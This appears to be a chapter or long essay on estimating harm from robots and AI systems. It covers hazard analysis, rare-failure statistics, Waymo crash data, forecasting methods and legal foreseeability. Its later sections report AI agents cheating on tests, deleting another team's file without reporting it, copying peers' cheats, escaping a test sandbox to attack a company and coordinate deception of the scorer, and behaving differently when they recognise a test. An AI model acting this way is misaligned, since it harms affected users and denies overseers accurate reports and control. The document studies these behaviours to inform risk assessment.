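To decide what to limit, engineers first need a list of hazards. Touzet and colleagues divide this work into building scenarios, which trace the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each one is. For the cleaning robot, an engineer could take each part in turn and consider what it might do to people, animals or property, whether or not anything is broken. Her first draft might look like this:

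| Hazard | How it could cause harm | Likely severity | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving body | Hits a foot | Slight | Low speed, soft bumper |
| Moving body near stairs | Falls on someone below | Serious | Floor sensors, stair gate |
| Rotating brush | Catches the hair of a child lying on the floor | Painful, sometimes serious | Motor that stops when the brush jams |
| Battery | Overheats and starts a fire | Possibly fatal | Automatic cut-off at high temperature |
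| Robot as an obstacle | Someone trips over it in the dark | Serious for a frail person | Warning light, no cleaning at night |
| Loose cable on the floor | Robot pulls a kettle off the worktop | Serious | Weak motors, instructions to clear the floor |

The table does not include the robot's path on a particular afternoon, and some of the hazards do not depend on movement at all. People can trip over a stationary robot, and a battery can catch fire in the dock. The battery is the robot's largest store of energy, and an engineer who thought only about collisions would have missed it. If it holds 40 watt-hours, it stores 144,000 joules, which is 800,000 times the energy of the moving robot.

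Failure modes and effects analysis, one of several established methods that Touzet and colleagues review, works forward from the parts in this way. Another, fault tree analysis, works backward from a harm. For the robot to fall downstairs, it must reach the top step, its floor sensors must miss the edge and the stair gate must be open. Closing the gate is therefore enough to prevent the accident. If the three conditions are independent, the engineer can multiply their probabilities to get the probability of a fall. Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis to find commands that are unsafe in context even when every part works. It suits robots like the Didabots in Zurich, which pushed cubes into heaps with all their parts working.

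Engineers can easily go wrong by assuming failures are independent. A Roomba has four floor sensors. If each missed an edge one time in a hundred, independently of the others, all four would miss it together one time in 100 million. But a robot that drives through spilt jam might pick up a reflective film over all four sensors. If the film made them all miss one edge in 10,000, the true rate would be 10,000 times the calculated one. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

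### A candle on the floor

Suppose someone leaves a lit candle on the floor. It weighs 300 grams and is 20 centimetres tall and 6 centimetres wide. To tip it over, the robot has to raise its centre of mass by about 4 millimetres, which takes 0.013 joules. The moving robot has about fourteen times that much energy. If the candle falls against a curtain, the house may burn down.

The limit of 0.18 joules was correct, but it applies only to the robot. The robot starts the fire, but the fire's energy comes from the curtain and the furniture. A slight push can also close a door on a toddler who cannot open it, or wake a dog that bites. A limit on contact energy therefore limits the harm a robot does directly, but not the harm that follows. Scharre accounts for this by treating a system's hazard as dependent on its surroundings as well as its task, so a self-driving car is less hazardous on a closed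 track than in a crowded street.

A defender of the argument can reply that knocking things over is a foreseeable kind of action. The engineer can tell owners to clear the floor of anything that burns, spills or breaks, or supply a barrier that keeps the robot out of a room, without predicting that the robot will knock over a particular candle.

This is a good reply, but it weakens the original claim that the robot will do little harm whatever it does and wherever it is. The engineer can now say only that it will do little harm in homes that meet certain operating conditions. Those conditions protect people only if she thought of things that burn, so the physical limit still depends on the list of hazards.

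### Harms that nobody put on the list

Scharre describes several accidents in which experts had overlooked a hazard. Eight F-22 fighter jets were crossing the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific when all their on-board computers failed. Tests had not revealed how crossing the line would affect the software. In 2015 a SpaceX rocket exploded because of a faulty strut that nobody had identified as a risk. In 2011 an earthquake cut off mains power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and caused a tsunami more than 40 feet high. The water came over the plant's 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators.

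In each case, people knew about the kind of harm but had failed to foresee a cause. Aerospace engineers know that computers can fail in flight and that rockets can explode. Fukushima's designers had prepared for earthquakes, floods and power cuts, but not for one event that combined all three.

A list of harms is likely to be more complete than a list of causes. A cleaning robot can injure someone in relatively few ways, such as hitting, trapping, tripping, cutting or burning them, but the chains of events that might lead to a burn are practically endless. Some precautions also work against causes nobody has thought of. For example, a smoke alarm will go off whether a candle, a battery or a cigarette started the fire.

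However, someone who has missed a cause will probably underestimate how likely the harm is. An engineer who knew that all the F-22's computers might fail, but didn't know that crossing the date line could cause this, would have greatly underestimated the chance of it happening on a flight across the Pacific. Sometimes the kind of harm is also new. If a robot cleaner builds a map of the home, a burglar could steal the map, and an engineer who considers only injuries and breakages will miss this however carefully she works.

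Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who called such accidents "normal" in complex, tightly coupled systems, where one failure quickly leads to the next. Scharre thinks that, given enough time, these systems will inevitably fail in ways nobody anticipated. But he considers it a misunderstanding to call complex autonomous systems simply "unpredictable". Their behaviour may be predictable and safe under most conditions, though nobody can confidently verify that behaviour under all conditions. He still thinks people can assess how much damage unforeseen failures might do.

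### When nobody can calculate the probability

Some scholars object to the word "risk" in such cases. Drawing on the regulation scholar Julia Black, Fry (2025) argues in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that certain AI technologies present "deep uncertainties" instead of risks, because nobody can calculate the probability or impact of bad outcomes. If a risk includes a probability, someone who has foreseen only a kind of harm has identified a hazard but has not yet predicted a risk.

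The objection identifies a real gap in the argument from kinds of harm, but the gap matters much more for some harms than for others. If a collision can cause a slight bruise at worst, the engineer doesn't need to know how likely one is, because even a collision every day would cause no more than a slight bruise a day. But suppose she can say only that each robot's chance of starting a fire in a year is between one in a million and one in a hundred. With 500,000 robots in use, she should expect anything from one fire every two years to 5,000 fires a year. She knows what kind of harm to expect, but the range is too wide for her to decide whether to sell the robot.

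Touzet and colleagues agree that great uncertainty about AI systems is likely to persist, but they see this as a reason to model the risks. Organisations can use rough scales when they lack precise numbers. The UK's National Risk Register, for example, places threats such as pandemics and cyber attacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. Using a rough scale is better than ignoring the risks, although people can mistake a guess for a measurement when they see it on a grid.

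Touzet and colleagues also surveyed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. Such guarantees answer Fry better than probability estimates do, since a robot that physically cannot reach the stairs will not fall down them. Touzet and colleagues think these guarantees are hard to obtain for current AI models, because developers train the models instead of specifying their workings by hand.

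Fry also argues that deciding what counts as a risk involves deciding whose interests matter most, and that the result tends to exclude marginalised groups. This criticism applies even to the cleaning robot's table. An engineer with good eyesight thought of people tripping over the robot in the dark and proposed a warning light. The light would not help a blind resident, who might consider a robot left in the hallway the worst hazard in the house. Asking a wider range of people would make the table fairer and probably more complete.

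### Agents that can do many things

An AI agent that writes code, sends email and spends money has far more options than a cleaning robot. If it can choose among 20 commands at each step, a task of 100 steps allows 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, sequences of commands. Some limits still apply to every sequence. If the agent can pay only with a prepaid card that holds £200, it cannot spend more than £200.

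Other limits are harder to set because harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. For example, an agent that needs permission to read customer records and send email could email those records to a stranger. An agent can also cause harm beyond what it can do directly. One that can only write messages may still persuade a person to transfer money, and the possible loss then depends on how much money that person has.

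A cleaning robot will not work out how to open a stair gate, but a more capable agent may find a way around a limit. Even an evolutionary search, which has no understanding of what it is doing, found a way to use a robot's gripper after the designers had disabled it.

The main reason to expect little catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models has been that they cannot yet cause it. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its Claude models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training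 of the models to behave well.

This reasoning is similar to the energy calculation for the cleaner. If a catastrophe requires abilities that a model lacks, nothing the model might do will cause one, so nobody has to predict what it will do. The argument from kinds of harm can therefore apply to a system with an enormous range of possible actions, and it applies even if the model's goals are bad.

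We can predict more about risk from an ability a model lacks than from one it has. Touzet and colleagues point out that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks themselves, because a model that can do something harmful may never do it. But if a model really lacks an ability, it can't cause any harm that requires that ability.

It is hard to establish that a model lacks an ability. An engineer can weigh a cleaning robot, but testers can only give a model tasks and see whether it fails. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in Anthropic's report, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on its capabilities from the results. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. That judgement also relied on the trend from earlier models and some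 information from Anthropic. In a more open-ended research task, the model had also made poor choices about what to measure and which information to prioritise.

Anthropic acknowledges related weaknesses in its own argument. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their capabilities may change suddenly as they grow. Its conclusion rests partly on the claim that its "threat modeling is sufficient". The engineer makes the same assumption when she treats her list of the cleaner's hazards as complete.

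Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious criticism, because a method that would have given a reassuring result whether or not the risk was higher adds little to the case for safety. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

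Their review was relatively brief, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. The reviewers' agreement that the risk was low is therefore an informed judgement by outsiders with limited access, and is much less certain than a calculation from mass and speed.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks it is still hard to put a confident limit on the risk that AI systems will try to escape human control, even over a period of months. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable systems would try to do so. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

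An argument that risk is low because a system lacks certain abilities also weakens over time. A 4-kilogram cleaner will still weigh 4 kilograms next year, but AI companies try to make each new model more capable than the last, so they have to establish the limits of each one again. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

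## Estimating how often an unpredictable system does harm

An insurer that covers 100,000 homes cannot tell which of them will burn next year, but if one home in 250 has a fire claim in a typical year, it can expect about 400 claims and set its prices to cover them. If each home has the same small probability *p* of a claim, independently of the others, the number of claims among *n* homes has a mean of *np* and a standard deviation of about √(*np*). For this insurer the standard deviation is about √400 = 20, so in about nineteen years out of twenty the total will fall between 360 and 440. A landlord with 250 such homes should expect an average of one claim a year, but in any year has a 37 per cent chance of none and a 26 per cent chance of two or more.

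An engineer can estimate a robot's rate of harm in the same way, even if she doesn't understand its behaviour. She needs enough trials to see a reasonable number of harmful events, because her estimate could easily be wrong by 100 per cent after four events and by about 10 per cent after 400. The conditions of the trials must also resemble those of later use, since figures for brick houses are little help in insuring thatched ones. She has to define harm before she counts it. If one tester records every bump against a foot and another records only those that leave a bruise, they may report very different rates for the same robot.

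### What a clean record shows

Tests often turn up no harm at all, and it is tempting to conclude that the rate is zero. Suppose each run of a robot has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the runs are independent. The probability that *n* runs all pass without harm is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how high *p* could reasonably be, set this equal to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

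*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a robot has done no harm in 3,000 runs, the statistical rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of harm at 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. If the rate were any higher, the chance of 3,000 runs without harm would be less than 5 per cent.

| Runs without harm | Upper bound on the rate | Harms a day this allows in a million daily runs |
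|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The chance that the rate is below 0.1 per cent depends on how plausible each rate was before the test, so the bound doesn't mean that this chance is 95 per cent. If a single run causes harm, the bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

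AI developers often publish results of this kind. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation that found no misgrading by one OpenAI model in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the model could still misgrade as often as about once in 930 runs.

### Driverless cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States then killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years. Kalra and Paddock argued that developers could not prove their cars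 safe by test driving alone before selling them.

Ten years later, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven almost that many miles, mostly carrying paying passengers. It had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 47 fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, a reduction of 94 per cent. This implies that human drivers would have had about 50 such crashes, and that Waymo had about three.

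Three crashes is a small count, so the fleet's true average could be quite different. A fleet that averages anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three. If the figure of 50 for human drivers is right, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 82 and 99 per cent.

These miles are not enough to settle the question Kalra and Paddock asked. Even if nobody had died, the upper bound would be 3 deaths in 220 million miles, or 1.36 per 100 million, which is above the human rate they used. Serious injuries are common enough to measure sooner. It seems reasonable to expect deaths to fall as well, but the injury figures don't show by how much.

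The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers used the crash reports that companies filed with the US road safety regulator from 2021 to 2024. They could not compare these directly with police records, because people fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies had to log events as minor as a car scraping its underside entering a car park.

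The researchers removed duplicates and events that were not crashes, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had gone off, for example, but not if someone had complained of pain and then left the scene. Of 736 crashes, 22 per cent qualified. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places and years.

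Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 59 and 75 per cent. The researchers' judgement about which crashes met their standard could matter more. If twice as many of Waymo's crashes had met it, the reduction would have been only 36 per cent. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively few miles.

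When Waymo had reached 170 million miles, the journalist Andrew Hawkins reported that some safety advocates call its data incomplete. IIHS criticises the national reporting system, which makes companies report crashes but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for its competitors. The claim that driverless cars are safer than people therefore rests on one fleet. The average crash rate for human drivers also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a driverless car can beat it without being safer than a careful driver. Robotaxis may also drive on different roads or at different hours from other drivers in the same city.

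These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but the result for serious injuries would reverse only if Waymo had left out dozens of serious crashes or the human benchmark were many times too high.

### Cheating by AI agents

Researchers have far less data on AI agents than on Waymo's cars, and they find it harder to define a failure. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For one test, the company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the results ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte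 file that another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is likely to cheat far more often than the other model on tasks like Gray Swan's, because the gap between their scores is much too wide to be due to chance. Smaller gaps could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it may cheat less often than a model that scored 3 per cent.

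An average over scenarios is also a poor predictor of how often a model will cheat on a particular job. A model could score 4 per cent by cheating once in every 25 runs on every task, or by always cheating in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled that scenario would see cheating all the time, and most other customers would see none.

At a rate of 0.8 per cent, a system would cheat about 8,000 times in a million runs, but only if those runs were like the ones in the test. Gray Swan chose the 25 scenarios it tested, and people's everyday tasks may give the system fewer chances to cheat, or chances it is more likely to take.

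The estimated rate also depends on what counts as failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) analysed 9,000 replies from each model and found that the ratio between two models' failure rates depended on the definition used. The broader definitions included replies that were gibberish or that merely failed to refuse a request.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) describes a small chess experiment that illustrates the problem. Hoang told OpenAI's Astra that the test concerned its "ability to play chess". Astra used a chess program on the same computer in all 20 games and won 19. Hoang then defined a player's own ability as its own knowledge and reasoning. Astra played the next five games without the program and lost.

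Hoang suggests that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. If so, the first rate of cheating was zero rather than 100 per cent. This reading would be more convincing if Astra had ever mentioned the program in its final reports. The change in behaviour is clear, but five games are too few to show that the definition always works. Solving (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of 45 per cent. (The rule of three would give 60 per cent, because it is accurate only when *p* is small.)

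User reports can reveal kinds of failure that no test included, but not how often those failures happen. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving AI agents and rates 121 of them, or 3.4 per cent, as severe. That percentage is not the share of all runs that go severely wrong, because the reports, like the anecdotes about evolved systems, leave out the cases in which nothing went wrong.

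### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A popular AI model handles far more requests than anyone can test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would contain about a hundred.

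Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn something from tests in which nothing goes wrong. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer once. Jones and colleagues therefore measure the probability *p* that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour, which reveals how close the model came to failing. Their method has four steps:

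1. Measure *p* for each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, where *S* is the fraction of prompts that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line to *S* = 1/*n* to forecast the highest score among *n* prompts, and convert it back into a probability.

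The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. In an invented example, one prompt in 100 scores above −2 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then adds 0.5 to the highest score:

| Number of prompts | Highest score | Chance that the worst prompt succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
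| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

To measure the method's error, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of prompts that asked Claude models for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from between 100 and 1,000 prompts and compared them with the worst result among up to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much too high or too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line method.

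These errors are large by the standards of insurance, but with a forecast that is right to within a factor of ten, a developer can still distinguish one failure a year from thousands a day. Prompts that the method's developers did not generate themselves are a harder test of it.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on real users' prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They divide the error into parts. Random variation in the test set usually makes the forecast too high. If the scores do not follow a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If users send a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set, the forecast tends to be too low, and fitting the line better cannot correct this.

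In a constructed example, a model had to keep a password secret, and specially designed attacks made up 0.32 per cent of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87 per cent chance of containing no attacks, while the 891 prompts that represented later use had a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the scores of the ordinary prompts gives no information about the attacks.

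Schwarzer and Niekum changed the model instead of the forecast. They trained it on many such sets so that its scores on a small test would predict its worst score in a large one. This reduced the squared error of the forecast on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They trained only fairly small models, and they warn that a model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer. Still, designing a system to be more predictable seems promising for robots too.

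Other researchers make the failure common, measure it, and then correct for what they did. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often. They sample *k* replies from the altered model and calculate

estimate = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the reply *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the original and altered models would give that reply. For example, if half the altered model's replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

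Reichherzer and colleagues use the difference between a model before and after safety training. They reverse the change that training made and continue past the original model until the failure is common. They then estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as they move back towards the safety-trained model. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to produce the rare event, and weight its replies as Angell and colleagues do.

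| Study | Rarest events | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000, from 500 samples | Matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | About 1 in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 in a billion | For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95 per cent of estimates within a factor of about 16, on average |

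Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of the rarest events, but only for small models and events that are easy to check, such as whether a particular word appears. All three methods require access to the model's inner workings and a failure specified beforehand. Their precision can also be misleading. Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Among 25 ordinary rewordings of the request, the highest chance was 19 per cent.

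### When the measured rate is wrong for later use

The most familiar problem is that conditions change. The 76 per cent reduction in Phoenix would have been a poor forecast for San Francisco, even for the same company's cars. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and later prompts from the same source, but Schwarzer and Niekum studied what happens when the two differ. When they tested the password model only on the mildest kind of prompt and treated the other kinds as later use, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Developers can reduce this problem by testing on a sample of real use, such as a small trial release, but people who want to misuse a system will keep looking for prompts that the trial didn't include.

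A large test can provide much less evidence than it appears to if its runs are not independent. Suppose a company tests a cleaning robot 100 times in each of 30 homes and sees no harm in 3,000 runs. If harm depends entirely on the home, for example on whether it has an unguarded step, repeating the test in the same home adds nothing. The company effectively has 30 trials, and the upper bound on the rate of harm is 9.5 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

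The same average failure rate can also describe very different risks, depending on whether robots fail independently. If a million robots each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, about 1,000 will fail every day. If they all share a flaw that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing on a given day, the average is the same, but on most days none will fail, and about once every three years they will all fail together. Insurers have the same difficulty with floods, which damage a whole street at once.

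AI agents can also influence one another. Vaid found that agents rarely cheated alone but usually copied a teammate's cheat if it had been accepted. The effect lasted when agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's scoring system. Because the agents shared what they found, they don't count as 1,200 independent trials.

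Evidence gathered before a software update may not apply after it. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Using the old rate to predict the new one would have overestimated it by a factor of more than three, but the next update could raise the rate. Waymo's 220 million miles go back several years and presumably cover many versions of its software. Its reported reduction in serious crashes was 92 per cent at 170 million miles and 94 per cent at 220 million. This gives some reassurance that updates have not made the cars more dangerous, although most of the miles are in both figures.

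Some AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and warns that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. Suppose a model cheats in 10 per cent of the runs it believes are real use, never cheats when it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten. Its measured cheating rate will be 1 per cent, while its rate in real use is 10 per cent. Repeating the same test would make the developers more confident in the measured rate without making it more accurate.

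A driverless car on a public road offers no such cue, because all its journeys are real. This is a strong reason to prefer evidence from monitored use when the possible harm is small enough to accept while that evidence is collected.

Rare severe events are the hardest to estimate, because common minor ones account for most of an average rate. The rate gives the same weight to a cheat on a programming exercise as to an attack on another company. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that the consequences of cheating could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may cheat in more damaging ways that are harder to detect.

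Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that minor cheating is a warning sign for situations where more is at stake. Some evidence supports this view. Faisal describes research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. This gives developers a reason to worry about a model with a high cheating score, but not a way to convert a 4 per cent cheating rate into a probability of disaster.

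Direct testing can't supply that probability either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a disaster happens in fewer than one run in 10 million, a company would need 30 million independent runs without one, and it would have to repeat them after any update that might change the result. For harms this severe, limiting what the system can do is usually better protection than counting how often it has failed.

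## What programmers can fairly be expected to foresee

An engineer can limit a robot's speed, list its hazards and count its failures in tests, and the robot may still hurt someone in a way she never expected. Her surprise may well be sincere, but whether it excuses her depends on whether she should have foreseen the accident.

### Did she, could she, should she?

Suppose a cleaning robot knocks over a lit candle and the house burns down. The programmer did not foresee the fire because she had never thought about candles. She could have foreseen it by looking at what people leave on the floor in a few living rooms. She also should have, because anyone who designs a machine that moves across floors ought to find out what it might knock over.

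| Question | Evidence that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did she foresee it? | Her notes, messages and recorded predictions |
| Could she have foreseen it? | The information and methods available to her at the time |
| Should she have foreseen it? | What a competent person in her position would have looked into, given the effort and the possible harm |

It is sometimes unfair to blame a programmer for failing to foresee an accident, even if she could have foreseen it. Suppose her robot does harm in only one of a billion possible kitchens. Simulating that kitchen would have revealed the problem, but she had no reason to choose it over the others and no time to simulate them all.

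A programmer may also foresee more than her job requires. If she used to be a firefighter, she may notice a danger that a competent colleague would miss. She should still act on it, because she knows about it.

Lawyers call harm "reasonably foreseeable" if a competent person in the same position should have anticipated it, whether or not the actual person did. A programmer's surprise at a robot's behaviour is therefore not an excuse in itself, since it reflects only her own expectations. If it were, less competent programmers would have a stronger defence because they foresee less.

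### The tea urn in the passage

British judges had worked out this standard long before anyone sold a household robot. In 1940, a church picnic party got permission to eat in a tea room that belonged to the city of Glasgow. Two men carried an urn of hot tea along a passage where about a dozen children were buying sweets. One man let go of his handle, for reasons nobody ever established, and the tea scalded six children. In *Muir v Glasgow Corporation* (1943), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the manageress did not have to clear the passage first, because she had no reason to expect an accident.

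Lord Macmillan, one of the judges, called the foresight of the reasonable man "an impersonal test". He said the reasonable man does not imagine "every path beset with lions", as some people do, or ignore obvious dangers, as others do.

The judges also guarded against hindsight bias, three decades before Fischhoff measured it. The manageress had testified that she would certainly have moved the children if she had known the urn was arriving. Lord Macmillan treated this as natural hindsight after a distressing event, not as an admission of carelessness.

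The test disregards what the defendant personally expected, but its result still depends on the judge's own expectations. Lord Macmillan acknowledged that what seems far-fetched to one judge may seem natural and probable to another. Most of the judges in the lower court had decided against the manageress.

A competent programmer should foresee more as the field gains experience. Nobody could fairly have blamed the first team whose robot walked on its elbows, but a team today should know that automated searches for robot behaviour exploit loopholes in the scoring.

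### Matthias's responsibility gap

The standard assumes that a competent person could have foreseen the harm. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel in Germany, argued that with learning machines this is often untrue of everyone involved. The argument of Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, runs roughly as follows:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
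2. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it picks up in use, so its original program no longer settles what it will do.
3. A machine in changing surroundings has to go on learning by trial and error. It will therefore make mistakes even when it works as its makers intended.
4. The makers cannot predict those particular mistakes. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that people lack.
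5. For some of the machine's actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.

Matthias calls this the responsibility gap. He adds that giving up such machines is not realistic, so society will have to deal with the gap.

One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but could not have predicted this delay. In another example, an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child.

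The premise about prediction is true of particular actions, but Matthias needs it to be true more broadly. Although nobody could have predicted when the robot dog would start to gallop, it was obvious that a machine running around a flat with small children might knock one over, and that a faster one would knock them harder. The manufacturer could have limited the dog's speed without knowing what it would learn.

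In a footnote, Matthias argues that a statistical prediction, such as 97 per cent of lifts performing within 1 per cent of the best possible, guarantees nothing about errors and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". Such a figure doesn't help decide who caused one executive's delay, but a manufacturer needs it to decide whether to sell the lift and what to tell buyers.

Matthias's medical example fits his conclusion even less well. A program checks patients for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. That seems right, but the reason is that the programmer foresaw both kinds of error and sensibly chose the less dangerous one, not that the programmer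 lacked control.

Some harm is nobody's fault, because everyone took proper care. This was already true of ordinary machines. Matthias describes a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a long delay, and loses it when it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. He says nobody is responsible, and society bears such costs collectively through taxes and insurance. Learning machines may make these cases more common, which would be a good reason to improve the insurance.

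### Who answers for a machine known to be unpredictable

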